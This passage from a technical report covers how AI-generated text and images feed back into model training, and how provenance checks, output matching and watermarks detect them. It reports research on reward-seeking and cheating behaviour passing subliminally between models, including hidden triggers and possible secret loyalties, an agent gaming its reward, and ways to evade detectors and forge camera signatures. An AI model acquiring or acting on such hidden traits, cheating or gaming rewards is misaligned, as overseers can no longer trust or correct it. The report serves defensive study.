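(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

units in return. With 100 people and both weights at 0.09, this product is 0.81. The echoes die away, and a piece of evidence counts about five times in total. With both weights at 0.11, the product is 1.21, and after 50 trips round the loop an early measurement counts almost 14,000 times. New measurements arrive too slowly to correct it. Qiu and colleagues proved that the group reaches the truth if the product is at most 1, and locks in a false belief if it is larger.

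Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give less weight to each opinion as a group grows, so even millions of users may not push the product above 1. People also check facts, and models learn from sources other than their users. The theorem shows how lock-in could happen, but it doesn't establish that any real chatbot is past the threshold.

The study looked for evidence from real use in WildChat, a dataset of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and GPT models over about a year. It extracted the concepts in users' messages, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and measured diversity by how distantly related two randomly chosen concepts were. The main analysis covered concepts about morality, politics and religion. If new versions trained on recent user data narrow people's ideas, the trend in diversity should bend downwards whenever the chat site switches to a new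 version.

The trend bent downwards at all three switches, although at one of them this depended on the measure of diversity. An analysis of the most active users found effects in the same direction on all six measures, but only two were statistically significant. Over the whole period, the diversity of these concepts fell in messages to GPT-4 and rose in messages to GPT-3.5. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say they don't know why the drops occurred.

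Machine-generated input also complicates this analysis. The team removed 97,809 conversations with widely repeated openings, most of which came from people using the site as a free API for their own software. Messages with pasted AI text could easily have passed this filter. If users pasted more of it over time, their messages would become more alike even if their opinions stayed the same.

Neither study followed an idea from a model to people and back into a later model. Yakura and colleagues documented the step from model to people for vocabulary, and the WildChat trends are consistent with a full loop. Such a loop plausibly affects the training of today's chatbots, since their developers train on user conversations, but this is an inference.

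Provenance checks can't catch the feedback loop in which people pick up words from a model and later models train on what those people say or write. Someone who says "meticulous" after a year of using ChatGPT is the sender, author and endorser of the sentence, so even a perfect detector should accept it as human. But the theory of model collapse relies on human data as an anchor from outside the loop, and Yakura and colleagues argue that human language is no longer independent of the models.

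Recording what each user had seen from the model might help more than recording who wrote the reply. Qiu and colleagues suggest that AI companies could run randomised experiments on their own chatbots. A company could, for instance, vary which version users see and compare what those users write afterwards.

### Traits that pass through harmless-looking text

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Learning* that one model can pass a preference to another through lists of numbers. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard every reply that contains anything except such numbers and the separators between them, and train a "student" model on the rest without showing it the instruction. The student becomes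 more likely to say "cat" when asked for its favourite animal.

The preference passed between models that started from the same base, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. The instruction pushes the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, and training on the numbers pushes the student in nearly the same one. When the researchers cancelled that push while the teacher generated the numbers, almost all of the effect disappeared.

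For example, the instruction might turn up one internal setting that makes the teacher answer "cat" far more often and, by an accident of its weights, raises the share of numbers ending in 7 from 10% to 11%. A student with the same weights can reproduce the extra sevens by turning up the same setting, which also makes it answer "cat" more often. In a different model, the setting that produces extra sevens may have nothing to do with cats.

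In later experiments, students picked up more than a teacher's favourite animal. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher to count letters and had it answer 11,000 unrelated instructions. A student trained on those answers improved at letter counting from 27.3% to 59.8%. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at a computer chess game that it couldn't win honestly. After training on the teacher's number sequences, the student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports that a student inherited an agent's preference for an unsafe action from records of safe tasks, even after keyword filtering.

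But the effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on the size of the LoRA adapter and disappeared when they trained all the model's weights. It also depended on the instructions that preceded the question. One student model, whose teacher had a preference for wolves, mentioned them in 50% of its answers when the instructions matched those used in training, but in only 13% when there were none. The effect may be more likely to persist in a deployed chatbot, because its operator often uses the same instructions for every conversation.

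Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, likewise found that the effect is usually absent when all the weights can change, and that more data strengthens it, which is a concern for anyone with a large training stream. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), the standard procedure with an instructed teacher had a meaningful effect in only one of four models.

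Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found exceptions to both apparent rules. In a model with 160 million parameters, a preference passed to the student even when they trained all the student's weights. Preferences also passed weakly between models with different architectures. Among students that outdid every control, the median rise in the probability of naming the preferred animal was 35 percentage points when teacher and student were the same Pythia model, and 2.5 points when their architectures differed.

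The form of the student's training data also matters. In the chess experiment, the student trained on the probabilities that the teacher gave to possible next words, which contain far more information than the words the teacher chose. Pasted text contains only the chosen words. Training on those alone was enough to pass on letter counting, but it failed completely in another of Dubiński and colleagues' tests, in which the student had to imitate a small random neural network.

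A developer may expose its model to such probabilities without any pasted text. For example, Zhang and colleagues' shopping assistants learn from the probabilities of a teacher model that was given the customer's complaint. Tang and colleagues found that a similar form of training can transmit preferences. A stray remark in a complaint might pass on more than the intended correction, but this is speculation, since neither paper tested it.

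Because the effect depends on a shared base, machine-written text in a training stream is more worrying when it comes from a model with the learner's base but different preferences. Suppose a company instructs a chatbot to promote its own products, and users paste its replies into the consumer version of the same model. If the consumer version is then trained on those replies, it could pick up the bias even from ones that don't discuss anything for sale. Text from an unrelated model would be less likely to have this effect. The learner's own output, produced without unusual instructions, would also be less likely to have it, because teacher and student would have the same preferences.

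Neither a human reviewer nor a filter that searches for suspicious words would find anything in such text. Knowing its origin would still help if the record identified the model and its instructions. The label "machine-written" alone would not distinguish the promotional chatbot from a harmless grammar checker.

This remains an inference about deployed systems. The experiments trained student models on large sets of one teacher's output, whereas a deployed model's data stream mixes text from many people and models. Editing may also weaken the signal. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that paraphrasing the text or shuffling the numbers destroyed the signal in earlier work, but Tang and colleagues found that numbers drawn independently, preserving only the teacher's frequencies, retained 40% to 92% of the effect in small Pythia models.

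### How loops could change a model's goals

Here, a model has a goal if it works towards the same result across many different tasks. A support chatbot might aim to solve customers' problems or to get thanked. As long as customers thank it only for solved problems, the two aims lead to the same behaviour, and training rewards both equally. Once customers also thank it for failures, training favours the second aim.

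Kongsilp's runs show that false approval can teach a model to fail, but the models mostly lost the ability to finish their tasks, and nothing suggests that they had begun to pursue thanks. Cursor's coding agent is a better example of a model pursuing reward. It issued invalid commands to avoid negative rewards, which hurt the programmer, although this could have been a narrow habit rather than a goal.

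Users would normally complain about such a drift. If they gradually adopt the model's standards, they will complain less, and their ratings will start to reinforce its habits. There is little evidence for this step, since the human studies measured vocabulary and the diversity of concepts, not whether people became worse at judging answers.

Subliminal learning could change a model's aims without anyone approving bad behaviour. The student model in the chess experiment was trained only on numbers, yet it became more willing to cheat. Dubiński and colleagues are mainly concerned about subtler traits, such as secret loyalty to a person or government. Because these are hard to create and measure, they tested simpler traits as substitutes. They describe their results as proof that complex traits can pass between models, but leave open how often this would happen in practice.

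The effect might fade over time. The chess student acquired roughly half of its teacher's extra tendency to cheat. If each new model started afresh and inherited half of its predecessor's tendency, only about 3% would remain after five generations. An online learner, however, keeps its weights from one update to the next, so a trait can persist without passing through the data again. Good behaviour can also spread from teacher to student. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026), a well-behaved teacher could correct a badly behaved student, even when the training text matched the data that had caused the problem.

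Testing each version before release should catch many harmful changes, but some appear only under particular conditions. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, then trained a student model on the teacher's number sequences. The student answered in French on 23.5% of the prompts with women's names that the teacher had trained on, and never on those with men's names. A test set without women's names would have missed the change, and so would anyone reading the student's training data, which contained no French.

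## Matching incoming text against a provider's own output records

A provider can recognise its own model's output with near certainty, because its own servers produced it. When a chatbot's reply comes back in a later message, the company can search its records for the same words instead of judging whether the style sounds like a machine. The search finds only the model's own output, but the simplest form of model collapse comes from training on that output.

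### Labelling text as the model writes it

A chat log already records which turns came from the user and which from the model. The provider can use this to label every span (a continuous stretch of text) with its role, the model version, the time and the conversation. Labels for whole messages are too coarse, because one message can contain a user's question, a pasted reply and a paragraph from a web page.

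A code editor needs labels for individual lines. Git blame, the standard command for finding who last changed a line, can't show whether a person or an AI made the change (Thoughtworks, *Agent Trace*, 2026). Under Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), a draft specification that several other toolmakers support, an editor records the contributor for each range of lines as human, AI, mixed or unknown, and can add the model's name and a link to the conversation. Because line numbers shift as a file grows, the record can also include a hash, a short code computed from the text. The hash stays the same when the lines move but changes if anyone edits them.

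The "mixed" label covers both AI code that a person edited and human code that an AI edited. A developer who wants to learn from programmers' corrections needs to know which happened, so they have to keep the code from before and after the edit.

### A letter that comes back with two new sentences

Suppose the woman with the broken boiler ends up with a letter of ten sentences, each 20 words long. The next day she rewrites two separate sentences in the middle, pastes the letter into a new chat and asks for a firmer tone.

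The provider can start with exact matching. It stored a hash of each sentence when the model wrote the letter, and it now hashes each incoming sentence and finds eight matches. A single hash of the whole letter would have matched nothing. The hashes also have to be long enough. The hash in Cursor's example has eight hexadecimal digits, which allow about 4.3 billion values. That is enough for one software project, but if the provider had stored a billion sentences, a new sentence would have a 21% chance of matching one by accident.

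Next, the provider can measure how much of the letter survived. It splits both versions into overlapping five-word sequences (words 1 to 5, words 2 to 6, and so on). A 200-word letter has 196 of them. Each of the two rewritten sentences changes 24, including those that overlap neighboring sentences, so 148 survive. If the new sentences are as long as the old ones, the two versions together contain 196 + 196 − 148 = 244 different sequences and share 148 of them, or 61%. This share is the Jaccard similarity.

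Comparing the letter with every stored reply in this way would take too long, so the provider uses a shortcut called MinHash. It applies a random hash function to all the sequences in a text and keeps only the smallest result. Any of the 244 sequences is equally likely to produce the smallest value, and the two versions agree if it is one of the 148 they share. The chance of agreement is therefore 61%, the same as the Jaccard similarity. The provider repeats this with 128 functions, divides the results into 32 groups of four, and retrieves only stored texts that agree on all four values in at least one group. It finds the original letter with a probability of

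1 − (1 − 0.61⁴)³² ≈ 99%.

If she had pasted the letter into a message with 600 words of her own, the similarity would drop to 18% and the chance of finding the letter to about 3%. Splitting long messages into passages before the search prevents this drop.

The two rewritten sentences still have no match, but the provider can now compare them with the sentences they replaced. If she changed "recently" to "on 3 October", she supplied a fact the model lacked, which may be more useful for training than anything else in the message. The provider can label the request for a firmer tone as hers, the eight matched sentences as its model's, and the two rewritten ones as edits by an unknown author, since another chatbot could have written them.

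These labels have to stay attached to the text in every later copy. Once privacy software has replaced the landlord's name with a placeholder, for example, that sentence's hash no longer matches and the positions of later words may shift. It is safer to run the search before the privacy software and attach the labels to individual tokens. If another model shortens the conversation, as in *Echo*, the provider also has to log that model's output, or the shortened version will enter the training data without a label.

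### Searching for paraphrases

If another chatbot had rewritten the whole letter, few five-word sequences would have survived. Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, proposed searching by meaning instead. The provider converts every reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. A new text with embedding *y′* gets a score equal to its closest similarity to any stored reply *yᵢ*:

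score = maxᵢ (*y′* · *yᵢ*) / (|*y′*| |*yᵢ*|).

The provider flags the text if the score exceeds a threshold. The team also tried BM25, an older search method that looks for shared words and gives rare ones more weight.

"Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense" tested whether a provider can still match text to its output records after the text has been paraphrased. The paper used an 11-billion-parameter model, built for the test, that rewrites and reorders whole paragraphs. It then searched for the model's paraphrases in databases of 15 million machine-generated passages, one based on Project Gutenberg books and one on Wikipedia. With the threshold set at a false-positive rate of 1%, the search found 97.3% of the book paraphrases and 80.4% of the Wikipedia ones.

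In a smaller test on long answers from GPT-2 XL, BM25 found 97.8% of the most heavily rewritten versions. A watermark, which needs no database, identified 55.8% of them. BM25 also beat the embeddings 95.2% to 75.4% when the database contained answers from three models. Names and other rare words probably survive paraphrasing more often than one would expect.

As the databases grew from one million to 15 million entries, the detection rate fell from 98.3% to 97.3% for books and from 90.0% to 80.4% for Wikipedia. A larger database is more likely to contain something that resembles a given human text. If a text has a 1% chance of a false match among a million entries, its chance among 15 million is about 1 − 0.99¹⁵, or 14%. The provider has to raise the threshold to bring that chance back to 1%, and more paraphrases then go undetected.

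Krishna and colleagues put ChatGPT's traffic at 2 billion visits a month in 2023. At one reply per visit, a month's output would be more than 130 times the size of their largest database. If the Wikipedia rate kept losing 9.6 points with every fifteenfold increase, it would fall to about 63% after one month. This extrapolation is crude, and better search methods could achieve a higher rate. Only a provider is likely to have the records needed to test the estimate.

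Length is a bigger problem for chat, because many messages are shorter than 50 tokens. BM25's performance levelled off only at around that length, and with only 20 words to search for, it found fewer than a quarter of the paraphrases.

Later work has cited and adapted the idea, but the 2023 experiment remains the main evidence for it. *Findings of the Counter Turing Test* (2026) still presents stored outputs and semantic search as a defence against paraphrasing. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) describes an experiment in which five rounds of paraphrasing reduced accuracy by 75%, though it's unclear whether the final texts kept their original meaning. *FAID* (2025) uses a database of embeddings to help a classifier recognise unfamiliar styles of machine writing, but this can't establish that a particular model wrote a particular passage.

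Searching for exact wording at scale has made clearer progress. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's replies with all 4.6 trillion tokens of its training data in about 4.5 seconds per reply. The system sorts every position in the data alphabetically by the text that follows it, so it can look up a phrase the way a reader looks up a word in a dictionary. A provider would instead search its model's output for users' messages, which is a similar technical problem. At the 2023 estimate of a trillion tokens a month, 4.6 trillion tokens would cover between four and five months of ChatGPT's replies. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a more compact index for 46 terabytes of text, which took 50 days to build on one machine or 19 hours on 75.

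Most users who paste a reply back aren't trying to hide anything, so exact and near-exact matching may catch most of the output that comes back. A provider can also search the recent replies sent to the same account first. With a few hundred candidates instead of billions, it can accept looser matches without many false alarms. It would still need to search the full database to catch a reply that the user emailed to a colleague, who then pasted it in from another account.

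### Matches that don't identify the author

A common sentence such as "Please let me know if you have any questions" will match millions of stored replies, whether a person or a model wrote it. Liu and colleagues reduce such matches by multiplying the frequencies of the words in each matching span and keeping the spans with the lowest products. Five words that each make up 1% of all text give a product of 10⁻¹⁰, while five that each make up 0.01% give 10⁻²⁰. This method favours long spans with unusual words, and it retrieved more relevant documents than selecting spans by length alone. A provider could use a similar cut-off for its own matches, though very short answers and standard lines of code will remain ambiguous.

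A model can also reproduce text that a person wrote. If it has recited the Gettysburg Address to one user, the search will attribute Lincoln's words to the model when another user pastes them. Krishna and colleagues suggest searching the training data as well, because a passage found in both places is probably memorised.

Users' own writing can cause a similar error. Someone may ask a chatbot to polish a paragraph and later send the original to a colleague, who pastes it into the same chatbot. *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025) describes a dataset of AI-polished texts limited to those with a semantic similarity of at least 0.85 to the human original. A search by meaning could easily match such an original to the polished version in the provider's records and flag a paragraph that a person wrote unaided. To avoid this, the provider has to check whether the words or ideas appeared in a user's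 message before they appeared in the model's reply.

### Paste events and typing records

A chat page can also record how text entered the message box. When a person types, the browser usually registers an input event for every character, while a paste inserts a whole passage at once. *FP-Agent* (2026), a study of AI agents that browse the web, found that counting these events helps distinguish typed text from text that was pasted or that a program inserted directly.

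Grammarly's Authorship tool uses such evidence to track how a document was written. It distinguishes typed text from text pasted from a browser source or an unknown source. According to Plagiarism Today's *Grammarly Updates Authorship, Improves Labeling* (2025), the "Unknown" category also included text that Google's Gemini had generated in Google Docs, because nobody had typed or pasted it.

People paste error messages, emails and their own drafts as well as model output, so the fact that text was pasted is weak evidence of who wrote it. It is more useful when combined with output records. A pasted passage that matches the model's reply from the day before almost certainly came from that reply, while a match with a short typed sentence is more likely to be a coincidence.

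Typing records might reveal someone who copies a chatbot's answer by hand. *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification* (2026) summarises research on how writers pause to plan, type in bursts that correspond to clauses, and go back to revise. Someone who is copying mostly just reads and types. *Test Security in Remote Testing Age* (2024) cites a controlled experiment by Zhang, Deane and Hao in which a classifier distinguished copied from original writing with over 95% accuracy.

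However, an exam essay provides much more evidence than a 12-word chat message, and people can imitate the pauses. Condrey (2026) concludes in *On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection* that the timing-based systems he tested can confirm that a person typed the text, but not that they composed it.

### Missing records, retention and privacy

A match is strong evidence that the provider's model wrote a passage, but the lack of one is weak evidence that a person did. The shop that received Ana's complaint has no record of what ChatGPT wrote for her, so its search would find nothing. Text from a model that someone runs on their own computer may leave no record with any provider. If the shop's own chatbot wrote 20% of the machine-written text in its stream, even a perfect search would identify only that 20%.

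Matching also fails if the provider has deleted the record. If a user who declined training saves one of Claude's replies in a document, and a colleague pastes it back two months later, the original record may be gone under Anthropic's 30-day limit. Storage space is hardly the obstacle to keeping records longer, since Krishna and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT's output would take up only 5 terabytes a month.

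A provider could delete the text and keep only hashes, but this doesn't make the records anonymous. Anyone with access to ordinary hashes could guess a sentence, such as a patient's name with a diagnosis, hash it, and check for a match. Using a secret key in the calculation would stop outsiders from doing this. Embeddings are harder to make safe because they must preserve meaning to be useful. Opening the search to the public adds another risk, since even yes-or-no answers can reveal what the database contains. A provider that only filters its own training data can keep the search private.

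Krishna and colleagues argued that detecting AI text could justify temporarily overriding deletion requests under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. They pointed to the law's exceptions for freedom of expression and legal claims. A company that only wants cleaner training data would probably find it harder to rely on them.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) also favours limited records. It is voluntary and helps companies comply with the EU AI Act's rules on marking AI output. The first draft required logging "where necessary", according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), but in the final version logging is optional and not sufficient on its own. Companies that log text for this purpose must limit the log to output, give users control over what it contains and how long it is kept, and delete it once it is no longer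 needed.

A provider that logs only outputs can tell that its model once produced a sentence, but not whether the model was repeating the user's prompt. To know that, it also needs the user's side of the conversation. It may already have this for people who agreed to training, but a model reply pasted into their chats could have been generated for someone who didn't agree.

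## Signed provenance metadata

A provider's output records don't cover images and documents made with other companies' tools. A signed label inside the file can cover some of these. The main standard for such labels is Content Credentials, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body with more than 500 members. A Content Credential records a file's origin and history, and its digital signature makes later tampering detectable.

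### What a Content Credential contains

Suppose Ana photographs her faulty kettle with a camera that supports the standard and attaches the picture to her complaint. The camera adds a Content Credential, technically called a "manifest", to the image file. In the C2PA specification (2026), a manifest has three parts. Assertions are statements about the file, such as the camera model or the location. The claim lists the assertions and a hash of each. The claim signature is a digital signature that the camera computes from the claim with a private key. Anyone can check it with the matching public key.

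One assertion has to contain a hard binding, which is a hash of the image. The manifest usually sits inside the file, so the hash leaves out the manifest's bytes. In one of the specification's examples, the manifest takes up 4,213 bytes and the hash covers everything else.

If someone retouches the kettle, the image will therefore no longer match its hash. They could insert a new hash, but then the assertion would no longer match the claim. Changing the claim as well would invalidate the signature, and they can't produce a new one without the private key. They could, however, delete the manifest.

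A certificate identifies the owner of the key, such as a camera maker or a software company. C2PA keeps a trust list of authorities that issue certificates for this purpose. Anyone can create a key and a certificate, and the resulting signature will pass the mathematical check, but the certificate won't trace back to an authority on the list. A trusted timestamp can show that a certificate was valid when the camera signed, so the credential remains usable after the certificate expires.

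If Ana uses AI in a compatible editor to remove the clutter behind the kettle, the editor adds a second manifest to the photo. It lists the original photo as an "ingredient", includes the original's manifest, and records the opening and the edit as separate actions. It can also give the exact rectangle that the AI changed. A collage has several ingredients, each of which may have its own ingredients.

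The edited file doesn't normally contain the original image, so the shop can't recompute the original hash. Instead, the editor checks an ingredient when the user adds it and records the result, as C2PA explains in its introduction to the standard. The shop has to trust the editor for that step.

### Checking an uploaded file

When Ana's photo arrives, the shop's training pipeline should check it before any other software resizes or converts it, since either step would make the image's hash differ from the stored one. The pipeline looks for manifests in the file and starts with the most recent, called the active manifest. It computes the image's hash and compares it with the stored one. It then checks the assertions against the claim, the claim against the signature, and the certificate against the trust list. It must also check whether the issuer has revoked the certificate.

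Next, the pipeline reads the declared source type, a standard code attached to an action. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026), a guide to version 2.4 of the specification, lists three codes for generative AI. They distinguish files that a model created entirely, existing material that a model altered, and composites with at least one AI-generated element. Other codes cover edits by a person and, according to C2PA's *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026), capture by a device.

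A pipeline that reads only the code in the active manifest will mislabel some images. In one of the guide's examples, AI enhances an existing picture, and the enhancement carries the code for purely AI-generated media, so the pipeline would label a retouched photograph as wholly synthetic. It would make the opposite error when a person edits an AI-generated image, because the active manifest may show only the human edits, with the AI origin recorded further back. To avoid these errors, the pipeline has to read each code together with its action and trace the ingredients to their source.

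An optional assertion can also name the AI model and indicate how much a person guided it, and the prompt can be included as an ingredient. These details could help a developer judge the risk of subliminal learning.

Finally, the pipeline stores the result with the item. The record should include which checks passed, the declared source types, the signer, the certificate's serial number and the date of the check, because a "verified" label alone would omit these details.

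### What a valid, invalid or missing credential shows

A valid credential that records AI generation is strong evidence that a model made or changed the file, since few users have a reason to fake it, though someone who wants a real photograph dismissed as synthetic does. But the content may still have come from a person. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* notes that people use Claude to proofread, translate and convert files, so its mark shows only that Claude processed something. If Ana has Claude convert her photo to another format, the new file may carry a Claude credential even though she took the picture with a camera.

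The credential also describes only the file, not the message around it. If Ana uploads an AI-generated image of a kettle and asks whether it looks real, her question is still human input.

A valid camera-capture credential shows that a trusted device signed the file as its own photograph. It can't show that the scene is genuine, and C2PA doesn't claim that it can. For example, Ana could photograph a screen displaying an AI-generated crack, and the camera would correctly sign the file as a photograph. If the camera works properly, a developer can still infer that the file is probably not direct model output.

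A camera can sign a photo when it is taken, but documents have no equivalent. A word processor can record that a person typed the text, but that person may have been retyping a chatbot's answer.

A genuine file can have an invalid credential. If Ana crops her photo in a program that leaves the old manifest in place, the hash no longer matches. If she later saves the cropped version in a compatible editor, the new signature implicitly certifies the crop. An unknown certificate leaves the signer's identity in doubt, while a revoked one means that its issuer no longer stands behind it. The pipeline should record why a credential is invalid, because these failures call for different treatment. If a file is declared AI-made but its hash is broken, the original was probably still AI-made, because people crop pictures far more often than they forge such labels, but this is a guess.

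A missing credential proves nothing. Many tools never add one, and a screenshot or format conversion can remove it. Imagine that AI made 300 of the 1,000 images in a stream, that half of those 300 had credentials at first, and that 80% of the credentials disappeared on the way. Only 30 AI images still have one. If none of the human images do, the remaining 970 include 270 made by AI, or 28%. Learning that an image has no credential has lowered the probability of AI from 30% to 28%. (These shares are invented.)

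Some lost credentials can be recovered. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Durable Content Credentials* describes storing a copy of the credential online and hiding an identifier in the image as a watermark. If someone strips the metadata, software can use the identifier to find the copy. It can also search by fingerprint, a set of features computed from the image, although a fingerprint may also match a near duplicate. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) likewise describes watermarks as a way to preserve a signal when metadata doesn't survive.

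### When a camera signs the wrong picture

Nikon added Content Credentials to its Z6III camera in late August 2025. By early September, a user named Adam Horshack had shown that the camera would sign a picture it hadn't taken.

Videomaker's *Nikon announces temporary suspension of its Authenticity Service* describes how Horshack got a Nikon Z6III to sign a picture taken with another camera. He photographed a graphic that read "Hacked by Horshack!" with a Z6III on which the signing function wasn't active, then moved the memory card to one on which it was. Using the second camera's multiple-exposure mode, he combined the picture with a blank frame taken with the lens cap on. The result looked like the first picture but had the second camera's signature, and the Content Authenticity Initiative's online checker accepted it as genuine.

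The camera had applied a real key to the wrong image, so he hadn't broken any encryption. Accounts differ on which raw files the trick worked with. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) describes combining raw files from Z6III cameras, while Heise's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* reports that a raw file from any camera would do. Videomaker warns that someone could use the method to get an AI-generated image signed.

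Nikon suspended the service and revoked every certificate issued for it. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that honest users also lost their proof of provenance. The forged images could still pass because the available validation tools didn't check for revocation by default. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that the images failed only when Horshack forced the check. He asked the developers of one widely available tool to make the check standard.

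A training pipeline with the default settings could have kept accepting these images as camera originals. Even a careful pipeline would have accepted any that arrived before the revocation. A developer that stored the data and the certificates' serial numbers can find the affected images and correct their labels, but an online learner may already have trained on them.

C2PA now runs a conformance programme, and the Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* points to a public list of products that have passed. The programme may catch some faulty products before release, but a signature can still prove only that a particular key signed a particular claim.

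### Signed metadata for text

A PDF can hold a manifest, as an image can. In an example from C2PA, an AI writing assistant generated paragraphs 3 to 5 of a section, and the manifest records their position in the document. A developer could separate those paragraphs from the rest before training. However, some writing tools can't identify AI-generated regions, and the standard allows those tools to leave them out of the manifest.

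Plain text has no separate place for metadata, but version 2.3 of the C2PA specification, published in January 2026, added a way to embed a manifest in it. Version 2.4 defines three methods for different kinds of text, according to PyPI's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*. A web page can hold the manifest, or a link to it, in its HTML, and source code can hold it in a comment. For unstructured text, such as a chat message, software writes the manifest in invisible characters.

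These characters are variation selectors, which normally choose between versions of the character before them, such as a plain and a coloured emoji. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, has 256 of them, the same as the number of values a byte can have. Software can therefore encode each byte of the manifest as one selector, as Constable and Hadley (2026) explain in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, a background paper for Unicode's technical committee.

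A manifest of 4,213 bytes, as in the earlier example, would add more than 4,000 invisible characters to Ana's complaint. If the complaint is 200 words long, that is over three times the number of visible characters. The method should let provenance survive copying and pasting. However, according to the docs.rs documentation for *c2pa_unstructured_text*, a software library that implements the method, the specification reserves it for cases where no other method is feasible.

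Text in a chat box normally arrives without signed provenance metadata. When a user copies a paragraph from a PDF, the clipboard receives the words but not the file's manifest. A chatbot's reply may never have had a manifest. Claude, for example, adds Content Credentials to files but watermarks its text.

Even an invisible manifest may be removed or stop matching the text. A chat service has good reason to delete invisible characters, because attackers can use them to hide instructions. If the characters get through, the hash was still computed from the original text, so it won't match if Ana corrects a comma or copies only one paragraph. A pipeline can check for these characters with little effort before it cleans the text, but most usable credentials will probably come from uploaded files.

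### Privacy and the people who leave credentials out

A credential can reveal more than the shop needs. The specification's camera example includes the photo's GPS coordinates, so Ana's photo of her cracked kettle might also disclose her home address. A credential for an AI-generated file can include the prompt. C2PA warns that prompts may contain personal data and that software should have the writer's consent to include a prompt.

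The standard addresses privacy mainly by not requiring a credential to identify a person. The core specification leaves human identity to optional extensions, and C2PA urges software makers to let people control what provenance data they include. An editor can also redact assertions, and the claim then records that something is missing. In an example from C2PA, a human rights organisation removes information about the person who filmed police violence, but can still use the credential to support the footage as evidence.

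*Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a World Privacy Forum report by Kaye and Dixon, says that missing metadata can itself reduce trust, a problem these options don't solve. People who omit metadata for their own safety may find that others doubt their pictures. C2PA replies that credentials are optional and that it doesn't intend to create a two-tier system. But its own FAQ has an answer beginning with "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without credentials.

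If a training pipeline accepted only signed photographs as human, the model would learn mostly from people with recent cameras and few worries about being traced. Further rounds of training would not correct this unintended bias. The developer can reduce the problem by labelling unsigned files "unknown" rather than "suspect". It can also delete the location and the prompt once the checks are complete, because a later search for revoked certificates needs only the certificate details.

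## How a text watermark is embedded and detected

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in the choice of words. The model embeds the pattern as it writes, and software with the right key can detect it later. The watermark remains when someone copies the text and pastes it into a chat box, because the words stay the same, whereas signed metadata rarely survives.

### Choosing the next word

A language model writes one token at a time. For each one, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the software draws a token at random according to those probabilities.

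Suppose the letter to the landlord has reached "The boiler has been", and the model gives "broken" a probability of 50%, "leaking" 30% and "faulty" 20%. Any of the three would do, so a watermark can influence the random draw between them, using numbers computed from a secret key and the preceding tokens. Anyone with the key can recompute those numbers and check whether the words agree with them more often than they would by chance.

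### Green and red words

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes the scheme that is easiest to follow. Before each token, the software combines the key with the previous token to seed a random number generator, which it uses to split the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. A fixed share *g* of the vocabulary, often half, is green. The software adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token and then samples the next token as usual.

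With δ = 1, each green token's weight is multiplied by about 2.7. If "leaking" is green and the other two words are red, its probability rises from 30% to 54%, and the red words can still be chosen.

The detector doesn't need the model. It rebuilds the lists from the key and the text and counts the green tokens. A person who doesn't know the key picks a green token with probability *g* each time, so *T* tokens should contain about *gT* green ones. If the text contains *G* of them, the test statistic is

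z = (*G* − *gT*) / √(*Tg*(1 − *g*)),

which measures the excess in standard deviations.

If *g* = 0.5 and a watermark is strong enough to make 65% of the tokens green, a 200-token letter has 130 green tokens instead of the 100 expected by chance, and z is about 4.2. About one unmarked letter in 90,000 would score that high. A 30-token message with the same 65% has a z of only about 1.6, which one unmarked message in 20 would reach.

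At these settings z averages 0.3√*T*, so four times as much text gives only twice the score. The operator chooses a threshold for z, and the threshold fixes the false-positive rate:

| False-positive rate | Threshold for z | Tokens needed to detect half the marked texts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33 | 60 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 106 |
| 0.001% | 4.26 | 202 |

Detecting 95% of marked texts at a 1% false positive rate takes about 170 tokens. Stricter rates matter for a large training stream because, with ten million human messages, a 1% rate means 100,000 false flags and a 0.001% rate means 100. But at the 0.001% rate, the detector can't flag messages shorter than 17 tokens, as many chat messages are, even if every token is green. Sixteen coin tosses all come up heads about once in 65,000 attempts, which is more often than the one in 100,000 that this rate allows.

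A pasted error log may repeat the same line 50 times. If that line happens to contain many green tokens, counting every copy would make a human message look watermarked. Detectors therefore score each combination of a token and its preceding context only once.

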